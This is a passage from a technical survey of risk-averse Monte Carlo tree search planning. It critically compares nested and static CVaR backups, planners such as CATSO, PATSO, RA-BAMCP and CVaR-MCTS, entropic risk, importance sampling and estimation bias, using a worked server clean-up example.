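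The POMCPOW backup, as printed in the paper, gives every child the same weight. This works with continuous observations, because each child is a separate random draw, but it could distort the risk estimate when observations are discrete. In the clean-up, Script's first chance node would have two children, one for each place the script can end up, and the backup would treat the 10% branch as 50% likely. At alpha 0.5, Script would score 100 instead of 4. A designer with discrete observations should weight the children by how often the world model generated them.

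Pariente and Indelman tested the planners on LaserTag, a pursuit task with noisy sensors, and on LightDark, where the agent has to find its position near a light. Each planner ran 200 episodes with 4 seconds of planning per step and alpha at 0.1. The table shows estimated nested CVaR, where lower is better.

| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, average backup | 15.06 | 25.73 |
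| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW, average backup | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51%, so the planners do better on the measure they optimise, but the scores are rough. The scoring procedure drew only five next beliefs at each node. The worst tenth of five samples is half a sample, so each backup took the worst of the five. Five samples have a 41% chance of including a 10% event. For Prune, the worst of five would average about 12, while the correct value is 30.

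A follow-up by Pariente and Indelman, published in September 2026, gives a more useful test because it also measures returns over whole runs and counts dangerous events. It compares the planners over 500 episodes on each of four tasks.

| Task | Base planner | Return in worst 10% of runs, average backup | Return in worst 10% of runs, nested CVaR | Dangerous events per run, average backup | Dangerous events per run, nested CVaR |
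|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | PFT-DPW | −463.4 | −290.5 | 2.16 | 0.97 |
| LightDark | POMCPOW | −451.9 | −76.6 | 2.28 | 0.31 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | PFT-DPW | −51.8 | −62.5 | 2.83 | 3.60 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | POMCPOW | −44.9 | −33.1 | 2.79 | 2.18 |
| Continuous LaserTag | PFT-DPW | −67.3 | −60.8 | 2.38 | 1.59 |
| Continuous LaserTag | POMCPOW | −83.2 | −11.4 | 4.03 | 0.02 |
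| PacMan | PFT-DPW | −43.0 | −48.9 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| PacMan | POMCPOW | −67.6 | −41.6 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Nested CVaR improved the worst tenth of runs in six of the eight comparisons, including all four with POMCPOW. With PFT-DPW, it made the pushing task more dangerous. Risk aversion can't explain all of the improvement. In LightDark, POMCPOW had a mean return of −104.1 with the average backup and −21.1 with the nested one. A planner that had found the best average return would have scored at least as well as the nested version, so the standard version must have searched poorly. Tuning may have contributed, because Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner, including the standard ones, to reduce a tail measure of harm.

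The tuned nested planners looked only two to five steps ahead, which limited how much their caution could compound. Planners that applied CVaR only to the immediate cost also used shallow trees, so shallow search may have suited the tasks or the 4-second time limit. The results provide little evidence about nested CVaR over long horizons.

### CATSO and PATSO

Trinh and colleagues apply nested CVaR to fully observed problems with two planners, CATSO and PATSO. CATSO stores each action's results as counts on a grid, and PATSO stores them as weighted particles, but both pass single numbers between levels of the tree. The planners maximise the lower tail of reward, while the examples below use harm.

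When the search reaches an action node, it draws a random distribution for each action that is consistent with the results so far, a technique called Thompson sampling. It computes the CVaR of that distribution and adjusts it with the bonus

C · N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s, a),

which favours actions with few visits. It then takes the action with the best total, and the simulation continues as in ordinary MCTS.

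On the way back up, the search adds the discounted value of the next node to the immediate result and records the sum in the action's distribution. CATSO adds a count to the nearest grid point, and PATSO adds a count to a matching particle or creates a new one. Each action's score is the CVaR of its stored distribution. An action node's value is the average of its actions' scores, weighted by visits. When the search ends, the agent takes the root action with the best score.

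This average differs from the CVaR of all the results at the node pooled together. Suppose one action always does a harm of 10 and has 80 visits, and another always does 50 and has 20 visits. The weighted average of their CVaRs is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. In the pooled results, the worst tenth are all 50s, so the CVaR is 50. Pooling treats the agent's choice of action as chance. Pariente and Indelman's September paper includes a proof that, for costs, the CVaR of a mixture is never below the average of the separate CVaRs, so averaging is the less pessimistic option. Both figures are too high here, because the agent would choose the first action and do a harm of 10. Even the average is 8 too high, because it includes the visits spent exploring the second action.

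Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error at the root is at most a constant divided by √n after n simulations. The proof assumes a finite depth, bounded rewards, finitely many outcomes for each action and a unique best action at every node. It covers CATSO with a fixed grid, measured against the best value that grid can represent, and PATSO with no limit on particles. Approximation adds errors that do not shrink with more simulations:

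- CATSO's grid adds an error of order Δ/alpha, where Δ is the spacing between grid points.
- A cap on PATSO's particles adds an error of order ε/alpha, where ε is the Wasserstein distance between the capped and uncapped distributions.

At a single node, the grid bound is looser than necessary, because rounding to the nearest point moves each result, and therefore the tail average, by at most Δ/2. The division by alpha matters more for PATSO. When the number of particles exceeds its cap, PATSO merges the two closest neighbouring particles into their weighted average. This preserves the mean, but merging a harm of 60 with an equally weighted harm of 100 gives 80, which hides the worst result.

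CATSO's grid also distorts early estimates, because every grid point starts with one count, as if CATSO had already seen each value once. Suppose an action never does any harm and the grid runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 1. After 100 visits, the action still scores about 90 at alpha 0.1, because the initial counts fill the tail. After 10,000 visits, it scores 5. A finer grid reduces rounding but adds more initial counts. In the experiments, CATSO started with a narrow grid and widened it as new values arrived, which should reduce this distortion.

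Both planners also keep old results after the estimates behind them have changed. Suppose the search records zero damage for each of Script's first ten visits to the shared folder and the correct value of 100 for every later visit. After 200 simulations, 20 of which reached the folder, the worst tenth contains ten zeros and ten 100s, so Script scores 50 instead of 100. After 2,000 simulations, it would score 95. Pariente and Indelman's planners avoid this lag because they recompute each score from the children's current values.

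### Testing on whole runs

Trinh and colleagues compared CATSO and PATSO with UCT and two UCT variants that also store only single numbers. They repeated each test with 50 random seeds, used 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per search, and evaluated the recommended actions in 200 runs. The table omits the two UCT variants because they did about as well as UCT.

| Task | Alpha | Worst-tail return, UCT | CATSO | PATSO | Catastrophes in 200 runs, UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
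|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 0.25 | −10.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 119.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 0.05 | −31.70 | −31.37 | −28.24 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 0 |
| Risky shortcut | 0.05 | −14.55 | 0 | 0 | 8.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game | 0.25 | −16.00 | −5.61 | −13.71 | 21.12 | 2.02 | 8.46 |
| Guarded maze | 0.25 | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 | 61.70 | 1.32 | 0 |

PATSO had fewer catastrophes than UCT on every task, and CATSO did on all but the vehicle task. But both sometimes gave up a much higher average reward to avoid a small loss. In the treasure task, the risky option gains 500 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO took the safe 2 instead, a choice few people would call prudent. When a planner applies CVaR to reward, a large possible gain can't compensate for even a small loss in the tail, so harm needs to be measured on its own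 scale.

In the vehicle task, every possible cost of a road has a probability of at least 0.2, so at alpha 0.05 the planner assumes the highest cost at every step. Lanes have the lowest maximum cost because they always cost 4. PATSO's worst-tail return of −28.24 is close to the −28 for seven moves along lanes, which suggests that it nearly always chose them.

The planners optimise nested CVaR, but the table reports static CVaR, which can favour a different policy. A planner could find the optimal policy for nested CVaR and still not get the best score. Planning for nested CVaR usually beat planning for the average on these tasks, but the comparison didn't include a planner that optimises static CVaR, so we can't conclude that nested CVaR is the best way to improve the worst runs.

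The paper also reports how far each planner's root estimate was from the correct nested value. CATSO and PATSO had different worst-tail returns on three tasks, and each time the planner with the larger error got the better return. On the vehicle task, for example, PATSO's error was 5.06 and CATSO's was 1.43, but PATSO had no catastrophes in 200 runs and CATSO had 3.36. This could be chance, with only three cases, but it makes an accurate nested estimate weak evidence of safe behaviour over whole runs.

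Trinh and colleagues tuned alpha, along with other settings, for each task, and alpha also determined how many of the worst runs counted towards the score. A fixed alpha for scoring would have made the returns easier to compare. The catastrophe counts don't have this problem because their definition doesn't depend on alpha.

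## Limiting the tail average of the whole run

Under static CVaR, which is computed from the total harm of the whole run, Compress scores 4 and Prune scores 30 at alpha 0.1, the same as under nested CVaR. Script destroys data in 1% of runs, so its worst tenth of runs consists of that 1% and another 9% in which nothing goes wrong. It scores 0.01 × 100 / 0.1 = 10, compared with 100 under nested CVaR. A limit of 40 therefore permits all three plans, and the agent picks Script for its reward.

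| Alpha | Compress | Prune | Script, static | Script, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 30 | 100 | 100 |

The static score doesn't depend on how the world model divides a run into steps, but it averages any disaster rarer than alpha with milder outcomes. At alpha 0.1, a limit of 40 lets a plan do harm of 100 in up to 4% of runs. A designer who worries about disasters as rare as Script's needs an alpha near 0.01.

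### Why a node has no tail value of its own

The shared folder has a mean harm of 10 regardless of the rest of the tree, so averages are easy to back up. Under static CVaR it has no fixed value, because the number of its runs that fall in the worst tenth of all runs depends on outcomes in the rest of the tree.

Suppose again that the agent can stop the script at the folder, for a harm of 20. As before, the best plan for the whole run is to let it continue. Now suppose that a script that stays in the temporary directories has a one in ten chance of deleting a file that a running program needs, for a harm of 50. This happens in 9% of all runs. If the agent lets the script continue at the folder, the worst tenth consists of 9% of runs with a harm of 50 and 1% with a harm of 100, which averages 55. If the agent stops the script there, the 1% has a harm of 20 instead, and the average is 47. Stopping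 is now better, although nothing at the folder has changed.

The best choice also depends on how much harm the agent has already done. Suppose the worst tenth starts at a total harm of 50, so that only harm above 50 affects the score. An agent that reaches the folder having done no harm should stop, because stopping adds 20, which is below the cutoff, while continuing might exceed the cutoff by 50. An agent that has already done 50 should continue, because all further harm counts and continuing adds only 10 on average, compared with 20 for stopping.

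This causes the time inconsistency described earlier, in which the agent changed its mind at the folder and stopped the script. The change of mind also makes the original score wrong. The agent chose Script expecting a whole-run tail average of 10, but always stopping at the folder gives 20. Under a limit of 15, the agent would approve a plan that meets the limit and then carry out one that exceeds it.

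### Adding the harm so far to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott set out one repair in 2011, which is to include the running total of harm in the state. It relies on the earlier formula for CVaR, the lowest value of w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / alpha over all cutoffs w. For a fixed w, the only thing left to calculate is a mean, which the planner can back up as usual. The running total has to be in the state because the excess over w depends on it. The planner solves the problem for each w and keeps the lowest result. For Script with the option to stop, some of the results are:

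| w | Let the script continue | Stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 19 | 20 |
| 20 | 28 | 20 |
| 50 | 55 | 50 |

The lowest value is 10, reached when w = 0 and the script continues. The method finds the true optimum because choosing the policy and choosing w are both minimisations, so their order doesn't matter. The agent has to keep the same w throughout the run, because choosing it again at the folder would bring back the inconsistency.

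The formula also turns a tail limit into a limit on a mean. A plan meets a CVaR limit L if, for some w,

E[max(X − w, 0)] ≤ alpha · (L − w).

At w = 0, a limit of 40 at alpha 0.1 becomes a limit of 4 on mean harm. A planner such as Threshold UCT could therefore enforce a static CVaR limit by counting only the excess over w as harm. The conversion also exposes a weakness of static CVaR, which ranks plans exactly as the average does if they do harm in less than an alpha share of runs. The score of such a plan is its mean harm divided by alpha, which is why Script again comes out ahead of Prune.

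The repair makes the problem larger. If each of ten steps may or may not add its own amount of harm, there are up to 1,024 possible totals, and a planner that normally merges paths to the same state must keep paths with different totals separate. In a tree that never merges paths, each node has a single history, so the tree need not grow. But the leaf evaluator must take the running total as an input, and the planner must repeat the search for each w. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, add that running totals have no fixed range and that each solution works for only one alpha.

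### Passing down a risk level

Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a different repair in 2015, storing a risk level between 0 and 1 in the state instead of the running total. A node's risk level is the fraction of runs through it that are among the worst alpha fraction of all runs. For Script at alpha 0.1, the runs that reach the shared folder are the worst tenth. The risk level there is 1, so the right value to pass up is the plain mean, 10. By this standard, nested CVaR is wrong because it uses 0.1 again at that node.

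To find the levels, the calculation imagines an opponent who multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ:

CVaR at level alpha = the maximum over ξ of Σ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · (CVaR at s′ at level alpha · ξ(s′)).

No factor may exceed 1/alpha, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. For Script, the opponent multiplies the folder's probability by 10, from 0.1 to 1, and the level there also rises from 0.1 to 1. If alpha starts at 0.05 instead, the factor is still 10, the level at the folder is 0.5, and the score is 20.

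This is correct for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues went further and had the planner pick the best action for every combination of state and level. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that this method can fail to find the best policy, however fine the grid of levels. Several later planners adopted the method. The levels range from 0 to 1, so a grid covers them easily, and a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every alpha. The 2023 result doesn't affect methods that track the running total.

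The calculation reverses the order of moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent then finds the worst reweighting for it. In the calculation, the agent picks its action at each node after seeing the risk level, which reveals what the opponent has done. Moving second can only help the agent, so the calculated score can be better than the true score but never worse. This is dangerous for a planner with a harm limit, because a plan that breaks the limit may appear to meet it.

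### The counterexample

Hau and colleagues measure reward, so the worst outcomes are the lowest. In their example, alpha is 0.5, and the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. If it gambles, the worst half of runs averages −14. If it takes 0, the worst half averages 0. This is the best average the agent can achieve, but the method reports 4.

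The opponent in the calculation benefits from making state A more likely, but doing so also raises the risk level there. Above a risk level of 0.6, the gamble is worth more than 0 and the agent switches to it. The opponent therefore stops at a probability of 0.6 for state A, and the value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

In a second example, the stakes are higher and the agent chooses the wrong action. State B now yields 200, and state A has three options.

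| Option in state A | Payoff | True average of the worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 600 with probability 0.75, −600 otherwise | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 400 or −100 with equal probability | 50 |

The method reports a value of 100 and chooses either the large gamble or nothing, both of which have a true value of 0. It never chooses the small gamble, which is the best option.

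Suppose the agent chooses nothing. Half its runs return 0 and half return 200, so the worst half averages 0. To reproduce this in the calculation, the opponent would have to raise the probability of state A to 1, which also raises the level there to 1. At that level, the calculation has the agent switch to the large gamble, which averages 300. The opponent does better by leaving the probabilities unchanged, which gives a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100. This value is too high because the real agent reaches state A at level 0.5 and chooses nothing, so it never makes the switch that the calculation assumes. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that the failure can occur for any alpha strictly between 0 and 1.

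Godbout and Durand identify when the reported value is correct. It must be possible to assign every node a risk level so that three conditions hold: the levels reproduce the true worst reweighting of whole runs, each node's level equals the probability-weighted average of the levels that follow it, and the policy takes its actions at those levels. The example can't satisfy all three, because the true reweighting requires a level of 1 in state A, while the policy chooses to do nothing only at levels up to 0.5.

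A policy that ignores the risk level meets the last condition automatically, which explains why the method works for evaluating a fixed policy. The method also works for some policies that use the level. Godbout and Durand give an example that takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and chooses nothing below that. Its reported value is 50, which is correct and optimal.

They also prove that no single policy of this kind can be best for every starting alpha. In the same example, starting alphas of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in state A, but the best options there are nothing, the small gamble and the large gamble respectively. They recommend solving for one alpha at a time. They leave open whether every policy has a version with a correct reported value.

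Hau and colleagues found that value at risk, the cutoff where the tail begins, does have an exact decomposition for choosing actions. But it is a poor substitute for CVaR in the clean-up, because Script's value at risk at the worst 10% is 0 and would stay 0 even if the disaster were a thousand times worse.

### Tree search against an opponent

Two years earlier, *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, built Chow's decomposition into MCTS. Their planner, RA-BAMCP, is for an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities but has a prior belief about them. The tail average therefore covers both bad luck and the chance that the true probabilities are less favorable than expected.

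The tree has an extra layer of nodes for the opponent. The agent chooses an action, the opponent chooses the factors that reweight the next states, and the search draws a state from the new probabilities. Because the opponent has infinitely many choices, the planner adds them by progressive widening. It decides which to try next by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The planner estimates values with ordinary running means.

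The agent's nodes include the risk level, so the agent again chooses actions using knowledge it shouldn't have. Hau and colleagues list RA-BAMCP among the methods whose optimality claims fail. But Rigter and colleagues tested it by running the chosen actions 2,000 times and measuring the returns, which don't depend on the faulty proof. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 and can place six bets at unknown odds. In the driving task, it crosses a road network with unknown travel times.

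| Task | Alpha | Worst-tail return, average planner | Worst-tail return, RA-BAMCP | Mean return, average planner | Mean return, RA-BAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 0.03 | 0.00 | 9.98 | 59.36 | 10.00 |
| Betting | 0.2 | 17.07 | 20.09 | 59.36 | 46.84 |
| Driving | 0.03 | 5.56 | 23.51 | 50.16 | 29.56 |
| Driving | 0.2 | 21.46 | 27.76 | 50.16 | 38.33 |

RA-BAMCP improved the tail average in all four comparisons, though in betting at alpha 0.2 the gain was only about twice its standard error. At alpha 0.03 it almost never bet. So the decomposition can still be a useful heuristic for search.

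The paper's claim that the betting results are near-optimal is less well supported. It rests on a comparison with value iteration, which calculates the value of every state on a grid. At alpha 0.2, value iteration scored 20.77 and took 8,620 seconds, while RA-BAMCP took 79 seconds. But value iteration used the same decomposition as RA-BAMCP, so both methods could have missed a better policy.

### CVaR-MCTS

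CVaR-MCTS, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2025, maximises mean reward while limiting the static CVaR of total harm. During the search it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + β_R · e − λ(s) · (estimated CVaR(s, a) + β_C · e − B(s)).

Here Q is mean reward, λ(s) is the node's penalty for tail harm, B(s) is its remaining budget, and e = √(ln N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))) is large for actions with few visits. The constants β_R and β_C set how much e adds to the reward and to the estimated harm.

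An action that the search has rarely tried therefore gets both a bonus and a penalty, with a net effect of (β_R − λβ_C) · e. If β_R and β_C are equal, this becomes negative once λ exceeds 1, and the search starts to avoid the actions it has tried least. It could then leave a safe alternative unexplored. Such caution would be sensible in the real world, but trying an action in a simulation harms nobody.

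After each simulation, the planner updates the penalty and the budget:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + η · (estimated CVaR − B(s)))

B(s) ← B(s) − estimated CVaR(s, a),

where η is a step size and the root's budget starts at the limit. The penalty update is the familiar price adjustment with a tail average in place of the mean.

The budget update is much harder to justify. Suppose the limit is 40 and the estimate for Script is 10. If the planner subtracts 10 at the root after every simulation of Script, as the paper's algorithm appears to do, the budget reaches zero after four simulations and then goes negative, although nothing has happened on the server. If it subtracts the 10 only when moving down the tree, the shared folder gets a budget of 30. But the 10 was a forecast of the harm that might happen at the folder, so the planner counts the same harm twice.

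Tail averages also can't simply be added across steps. If two independent steps each have a 10% chance of a harm of 50, each has a CVaR of 50 at alpha 0.1. The CVaR of their total harm is 55, so subtracting 50 for each step overstates the risk.

The paper's appendix describes a different rule, where the budget depends only on the harm so far on the path. This avoids double counting, but it still doesn't enforce a static limit. The folder would keep the full budget of 40, but its own CVaR at alpha 0.1 is 100, so the planner would penalise the plan even though its whole-run score is 10. A correct budget would limit the mean excess over the cutoff w.

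The budget, like the margin in Wasserstein-MCTS, is the same for every action at a node, so errors in it affect the choice of action only through λ. If the budget is too small, λ rises too far, which probably makes the planner more cautious than the limit requires.

#### The guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the true CVaR can exceed the limit when the estimate is within it. With tail fraction alpha and a single harm limit, the excess is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if every internal node has at least

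4 · ln(2/δ) / (alpha² · ε²)

visits. For a 10% tail, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 148,000 visits per node, far more than the total number of simulations in a typical search.

Even this understates the requirement, because the proof uses harm averaged over the steps of a run, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the driving tests, with 20 steps and a limit of 4 on total harm, a tolerance of 0.1 per step is 2 in total, or half the limit. A tolerance of 0.1 on the total would require about 59 million visits per node. The proof also sets the number of simulations equal to the number of steps in a run, although the two need not be equal, so it doesn't support the theorem as stated.

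#### The results

In a grid world with hazardous squares, CVaR-MCTS brought the average harm in the worst 10% of cases below the limit within 2,000 episodes, while ordinary MCTS never did. In the driving tests, CVaR-MCTS did better than every other planner except Wasserstein-MCTS. On the highway task, its average harm in the worst 10% of cases was 0.298, compared with 0.417 for an existing risk-averse MCTS and 0.563 for C-MCTS.

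The driving tests provide little evidence of the tail limit's value, however, because they contain almost no conflict between reward and safety. For all seven methods on all four tasks, mean reward and mean harm add up to between 0.98 and 1.00, so a planner that earned more reward did less harm almost automatically. Ordinary MCTS maximises reward and ignores harm, so it should have done well on both, but on the highway it earned only about half as much reward as CVaR-MCTS. It must have searched poorly, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the tail limit from the effect of whatever made the search poor.

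### Entropic risk

Another option is to replace the tail average with a measure that works step by step. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, from January 2026, uses entropic risk, which for a total harm X is

(1/β) · ln E[e^(βX)].

Larger harms count disproportionately, and β controls by how much. Near zero the measure approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. Its backup is

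Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + (1/β) · ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · e^(β · V(s′)).

Without discounting, this gives exactly the same answer as applying the measure to whole runs, because the exponential of a sum is a product and past harm factors out. At β = 0.05, the shared folder scores 55.1. Backing up that score gives Script 18.1, which matches a direct calculation from its final outcomes. Each node has one correct value, and the agent can keep to its plan without a running total or a risk level.

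| β | Compress | Prune | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10.7 | 54.0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 18.6 | 77.0 |

However, β is hard to interpret. Unlike α, it isn't a share of runs, and its effect depends on the units of harm. If the designer doubles every harm cost, a CVaR score doubles too, while Script's entropic score at β = 0.05 rises from 18.1 to 108. With discounting, an exact recursion also has to multiply β by the discount factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, β falls to about 35% of its original value after ten steps, so the planner becomes less cautious about later harm.

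A designer who wants to limit CVaR can still use entropic risk to get an upper bound:

CVaR ≤ entropic risk + ln(1/alpha) / β.

The lowest bound over all values of β is the entropic value at risk. Hau and colleagues show that a risk-level decomposition proposed for this measure fails even for a fixed policy, but a planner can avoid the decomposition by solving the problem separately for each β. The bound can be loose. At alpha 0.1, Script's true static CVaR is 10, but its bound is about 64. Prune's bound is 30, which is exact. Under a limit of 40, a planner that relied on the bound would therefore reject Script and choose Prune, as it would with nested CVaR.

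## How estimation errors grow on the way up the tree

A planner can use the right backup and still choose badly, because the numbers it combines are estimates. Some estimation errors shrink on the way to the root, but others stay the same size or grow.

### Tail averages rest on few samples

At alpha 0.1, a tail average over 100 simulations of Prune uses only the worst ten. If somebody needs the logs in seven of the 100 simulations, the worst ten contain seven 30s and three 0s, and the estimate is 21 instead of 30. If somebody needs them in thirteen, the worst ten are all 30s and the estimate is correct. Sampling error can therefore only lower the estimate, which averages 26.4. Sample tail averages are also biased low for other distributions, though usually by less.

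With nested CVaR, later steps have even fewer samples. Of 100 simulations of Script, about ten reach the shared folder, so the worst tenth of those is a single simulation. The correct score is 100, but the estimate averages about 54, and 37% of the time it is zero because no simulation destroyed the data.

The average backup misses the disaster just as often, but the resulting error is smaller. The folder scores 0 instead of 10, and because the script reaches the folder only one time in ten, Script's score is too low by 1. Under nested CVaR, the folder's score is too low by 100, and so is Script's, because the backup raises the folder's weight from 0.1 to 1.

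### A bound on the error of nested CVaR

Pariente and Indelman prove a limit on how far their sparse sampling method can underestimate nested CVaR. For a fixed policy and a search of d steps, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true score − estimate ≤ γ · R · D · √( 5 ln(3M/δ) / (alpha · b) ).

- R is the range of harm possible in one step, and γ is the discount factor.
- b is the number of next beliefs the planner samples for each action, so alpha · b is the number in the tail. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as many samples.
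- M = 1 + b + … + b^(d−1) is the number of tail averages in the tree. All of them have to be accurate at once, which makes the bound larger, but only through a logarithm.
- D = d + (d − 1)/alpha + (d − 2)/alpha² + … + 1/alpha^(d−1) is the depth factor. It adds up the errors from each level and divides by alpha once for every level an error passes through.

With three steps, D is 6 (3 + 2 + 1) when alpha is 1 and 123 (3 + 20 + 100) when alpha is 0.1.

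This is an upper bound, and typical errors are far smaller. With 100 samples per action, 95% confidence, no discount and alpha at 0.1, the bound is about 317R, even though total harm over three steps can't vary by more than 3R. Reducing the bound to 0.3R would take about 370 million samples per action at every node.

The factor of 123 is also larger than it needs to be. The proof divides by alpha because a few badly wrong values could all land in the tail, but it already requires every value one level down to be within its error limit. If no value is too low by more than 2, their tail average can't be too low by more than 2 either, so the division is unnecessary. Without it, D is 6 at every alpha and the bound falls to about 15R. That bound is still too loose to use, but it suggests that a small alpha mostly stops errors from shrinking on their way up, rather than multiplying them at every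 level.

### Simulating rare events more often

Importance sampling makes rare events more common in the simulations, then corrects for this by weighting each outcome by p/q, where p is its probability in the world model and q is the probability with which the planner sampled it. If the planner gives both steps towards Script's disaster a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a quarter of the simulations end with the data destroyed, but each of these has a weight of only (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04. The estimate of mean harm still averages 0.25 × 0.04 × 100 = 1. After 100 simulations, its typical error is 0.17 instead of 1. Without importance sampling, reaching that accuracy would take about 3,300 simulations.

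Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to DESPOT, a planner that draws a set of scenarios and looks for the plan that does best across them. Their method samples a state in proportion to its probability multiplied by the typical size of the returns that follow it, positive or negative. In one test, a version of the tiger game, the tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there carries a penalty of 10,000. The method therefore put the tiger there in 60% of scenarios. The planner was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while ordinary sampling did worse even with 500.

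| Task | Average return, ordinary sampling | Average return, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare, large penalty | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Mine clearing | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| Rocksample | 18.37 | 18.68 |

Rocksample has no rare disasters, and there the difference is within the margin of error.

The planner first has to learn what to sample, which took 50,000 offline simulations per task and a few features that the designer chose by hand. Those simulations used ordinary sampling, so a disaster that happens in one run in a million would have a 95% chance of never appearing in them, in which case the planner wouldn't learn to sample it.

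Long runs are another problem, because the weights multiply. In the Script example, a step on which nothing goes wrong has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Ten such steps have a combined weight of 357, so a few uneventful runs can dominate the average and make it noisy again. Luo and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

*Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a method called splitting. When a simulation comes close to a disaster, the planner continues it several times from that point and backs up the average result. The designer has to define what counts as close. With 100 simulations, ten continuations from the shared folder would reduce the typical error in Script's mean harm from 1 to 0.42, for roughly twice the work.

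Rare disasters also make it hard to set UCT's exploration constant. Kim and colleagues tested a choice between two actions that each had a 10% chance of losing 1,000. With a constant of 50, the search picked the better action only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A constant of 400 suited that problem but not a version without disasters.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

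Suppose an agent has ten actions, each with a true failure risk of 5%. Each estimate of that risk is right on average, with a typical error of 2 percentage points. The planner picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is usually one whose risk it has underestimated. That lowest estimate averages about 1.9%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the truly safest action, and that estimate is right on average. So the lowest estimate is, on average, at or below the lowest true risk.

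For independent, normally distributed errors and equally good options, the bias is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 30 options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so the lowest estimate in the example would then average about 1%. If the risk limit is 2%, all ten actions in the example exceed it. Each has only a 7% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of them will.

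The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ, though the original paper understated it in that case. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the estimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations apart, the bias is 0.07. Errors that all the estimates share don't add to the bias, because they don't change which estimate is lowest.

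In a tree, the planner makes this selection at every action node. Suppose each of the ten actions leads to a state with ten more actions, and every path still has a true risk of 5%. If the planner passes the lowest estimate up the tree at each node, the root receives the lowest of 100 estimates, which averages about zero. Averaging at chance nodes reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias. If each first action leads to ten equally likely states instead of one, each state's estimate averages 1.9%, and so does the mean of the ten. Selecting the first action with the lowest estimate then brings the average down to about 1.4%.

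Pariente and Indelman's planners have this problem because they take the minimum at action nodes. Trinh and colleagues use an average instead, which avoids the problem below the root.

MCTS can correct only the mistakes caused by sampling error. An action that looks safe by chance attracts more simulations, which tend to reveal its real risk. A neural network that scores a dangerous state as safe, however, gives the same score on every visit, so the search keeps returning to that branch without correcting the error. The more branches the search explores, the more likely it is to find one that the network has badly misjudged.

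Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in tests of language models with 7 billion parameters. The models wrote solutions step by step, and a trained verifier chose which partial solutions to continue. With one solution per problem, the share of grade-school problems solved was over 20 percentage points higher with one type of verifier than with plain sampling. With 16 solutions, the verifier-guided search had fallen behind plain sampling, and with 32 it was about 5 points worse.

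In an analysis of the other type of verifier, 77% to 89% of failures happened because the search discarded a partial solution that could have led to the right answer. On the hardest competition problems, the search was 24 points behind plain sampling at 32 solutions, and 33 points behind when the training data left out problems of that difficulty. The measure somewhat favours plain sampling because a problem counts as solved if any of the solutions is correct, whereas a planner has to pick one action. Still, the results show how a search can discard good options when it relies on an imperfect evaluator.

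### Correcting for selection

The simplest correction is to choose an action with one set of simulations and estimate its risk with another. The new estimate didn't affect the choice, so it averages 5% in the ten-action example. If it is over the limit, though, the planner can't just keep testing other actions until one passes. With one new estimate for each of the ten actions, at least one would again pass the 2% limit half the time.

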